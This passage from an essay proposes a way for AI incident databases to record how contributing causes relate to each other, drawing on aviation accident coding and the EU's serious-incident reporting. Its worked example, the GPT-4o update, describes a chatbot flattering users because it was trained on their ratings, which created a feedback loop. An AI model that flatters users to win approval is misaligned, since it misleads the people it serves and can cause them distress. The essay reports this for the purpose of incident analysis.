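Some of its inferences also rest on missing codes. If an accident follows a loss of control and no code records a fault in the pilot's response, the rules imply that recovery was impossible. It may have been, or the investigators may not have coded the response. An annotator of AI incidents who followed a similar rule would treat missing entries as findings about what happened.

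The rules would be hard to transfer to AI anyway. They rely partly on flight physics, which limits the possible sequences of events, and a dosing assistant and a chatbot have no such physics in common. McGregor notes that aviation accidents share a well-defined operational context, whereas people can use intelligent systems in any context.

Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a probability attached to each step, could store joint effects directly. Majumdar and colleagues object that these networks need detailed information and expert judgement, which are often unavailable for small-aircraft accidents. The networks also cannot contain loops, although a stall and a loss of control may each cause the other. AI incidents can also loop, as when a chatbot flatters a user, the user rates the flattery highly, and training on the ratings produces more of it. An annotator could get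 round this by entering each version of the model as a separate step, if the sources are detailed enough.

### The EU's serious incident report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets out what providers of models that pose systemic risks should tell the EU's AI Office about a serious incident, including a causal account, which outside annotators usually lack.

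Two of the items concern causes. The provider should describe the chain of events that led, directly or indirectly, to the incident. It should also supply a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs involved, the factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If the provider doesn't have some of this information yet, it should say so in the report.

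These questions suit interacting causes because a provider can explain in its own words that two training changes did harm only in combination, and it has the logs and model versions needed to check. However, the answers are prose, and the code has no structured field for how factors relate, so an official with 200 reports would have to read them all to find the failures in which causes combined. The code also doesn't require providers to publish the reports, so an AIID annotator may never see them.

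Signing the code is still voluntary in 2026, but the AI Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed. As adopted, the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. The GPT-4o update came before the code, and the distress the update caused might not have been severe enough to count as a serious incident.

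Records of how causes relate to each other could also be useful for another part of the code. Hoffmann notes that the code requires risk modelling, in which developers specify the pathways through which a model could cause serious harm, and she suggests her six mechanisms as a starting point. A developer who also knew which causes had been jointly necessary in past incidents could see where blocking one step would be enough to prevent the harm.

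### A minimal relational record

An AI incident record could store relations with a fairly small addition. The design below, which is the author's illustration and not a published standard, has one list for factors and another for relations.

Each line in the list of factors has a number, a short description, a source, and the annotator's confidence that the factor contributed to the harm. Three levels of confidence are enough: almost certain, probable and possible. "Possible" covers causes that GMF's annotators have to leave out because they are less than probable.

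Each line in the list of relations gives the numbers of two or more factors, the relation between them, the annotator's confidence in that relation, and the test used to identify it. The annotator first states which harm the record is about, then chooses from five relations.

| Relation | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Both needed | Removing either factor would have prevented the harm |
| Either enough | Removing one would have left the harm, but removing both would have prevented it |
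| One led to the other | The first factor brought about the second (record the direction) |
| Separate | The factors did different damage, or their effects simply add up |
| Undetermined | The annotator looked, and the evidence doesn't settle the question |

If two relations apply, the annotator records each on its own line. When the failure is a matter of degree, the annotator can use the sign of the interaction contrast to choose "both needed" if it is positive or "either enough" if it is negative. The annotator should enter the four failure rates under the test so that readers can check the choice or use another scale.

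The annotator should also record how the relation was tested, which matters as much as the relation itself. The best evidence comes from removing one change, measuring again, and then doing the same for the other. Rolling back everything at once gives much weaker evidence. Often the only evidence is an argument based on the reports, which the annotator should enter as "argument only". If someone tried to assess the relation but could not determine it, the entry should be "undetermined", with a reason such as "not reported" or "disputed". A missing line means that nobody has assessed the relation.

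For the GPT-4o update, taking the harm to be users' distress at the new model's answers, the factors could look like this:

| No. | Factor | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward signal from user ratings | OpenAI, The New York Times | Almost certain |
| 2 | Other changes, including memory and fresher data | OpenAI | Possible |
| 3 | Weakened primary reward signal | OpenAI | Probable |
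| 4 | Launch despite testers' concerns | OpenAI, The New York Times | Almost certain |

Three lines cover the main relations:

| Factors | Relation | Confidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Undetermined (not reported) | None | The rollback removed both, and OpenAI has published no test of either alone |
| 1 and 3 | 1 led to 3 | Probable | OpenAI's belief, with no published test |
| 1 and 4 | Both needed | Probable | Argument only: without the launch, few people would have used the model |

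An engineer could now find this incident by searching for training factors whose relation is "both needed" or "undetermined". If OpenAI later published a comparison of the separate changes, an editor would have to update only the first line of relations.

Each group in AIID manages its own taxonomy, so one group could start recording relations between causes without persuading CSET, MIT or anyone else to change their fields.

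### Objections to the record

Outsiders rarely have the facts to say how two factors are connected. An "undetermined" value lets an annotator record both without inventing a connection. Professional accident investigators need such a value too. "Not determined" was listed as a cause in 7% of the loss-of-control accidents from 2009 to 2017 that Majumdar and colleagues studied. They reasonably complain that such codes don't help to explain how pilots lost control.

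Even an entry of "unknown" can rule out some possibilities. In one accident, NTSB (2025) investigators concluded that something had gone wrong with the trim of the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, but could not identify what. They entered "Unknown/Not determined" against the stabiliser's control system, so the next investigator at least knows where to look. An annotator could likewise write "undetermined, but not separate" when both faults clearly affected the same patient. If nearly every relation stayed undetermined, the field would explain few incidents, but it would show how many postmortems don't establish how the causes relate.

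Hindsight is a harder problem. An annotator who knows that a patient had an overdose can easily see the switched-off check as an obvious step towards it and enter "both needed". The "undetermined" option doesn't help much, because someone misled by hindsight feels sure. Requiring annotators to record how they tested the relation helps more, because an annotator who has to enter "argument only" may notice how little supports the relation, and a reader can discount it. Stating what would have replaced the factor also helps. If the hospital's check had been on but had given so many false alarms that nurses ignored it, the patient might have received the same dose.

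More fields also take more time to fill in. Four factors make six pairs, which would take 18 minutes at three minutes per pair (an invented figure). That is several times what GMF's annotators needed for an incident with familiar labels. Entering "undetermined" saves no time if the annotator has to search the reports first. It is sensible to limit relation coding to incidents with a postmortem, a court ruling or an independent investigation, and to the pairs that those documents discuss.

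Software could do some of this work. *Multi-Label Classification of Contributing Causal Factors in Self-Reported Safety Narratives* (2018) demonstrates three ways to assign primary problems and contributing factors automatically, with a model trained on 4,497 aviation narratives. Relations between causes would be harder to automate this way at first, because there are hardly any coded relations to train on.

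Coders would probably also agree less often. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested a widely used scheme for classifying human error on military air traffic control incidents, and found low consensus on its categories among both the controllers and the human factors specialists who did the coding. Coders are unlikely to agree more about how causes relate, because that also requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

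Frequent use of "undetermined" could hide this problem. If two annotators each enter it for 90 of 100 pairs of causes, they will agree on at least 80. As with multiple labels, a project should report agreement separately for the informative cases, which here are the pairs where at least one annotator chose a definite relation. If agreement on those pairs is low even after training, dropping the five choices and keeping a short free-text explanation would be better.

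The last objection is that developers choose what to disclose. Recording a cause as "undetermined" doesn't solve this, because a company that never ran the tests would get the same entry as one that ran them and disliked the results. The source column helps somewhat, because it shows readers that every line depends on the developer. But companies that publish detailed postmortems will have more recorded causes than companies that publish nothing, and a careless ranking would make them look worse.

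Aviation deals with this through institutions. The NTSB is independent and has a legal duty to determine the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. It also has time to investigate, taking two to three years on average according to the FAA. US law and the NTSB's regulations bar the use of its findings as evidence in suits for damages, so a coded cause can't be used against an airline in those suits. An AI developer that publishes "both needed" about its own training and its own launch decision has no such assurance, and its lawyers may prefer that it publish nothing. Adding another value to a coding scheme can't change that incentive, but a regulator could by requiring developers to report tests of each change and releasing the results in a form that annotators can use.
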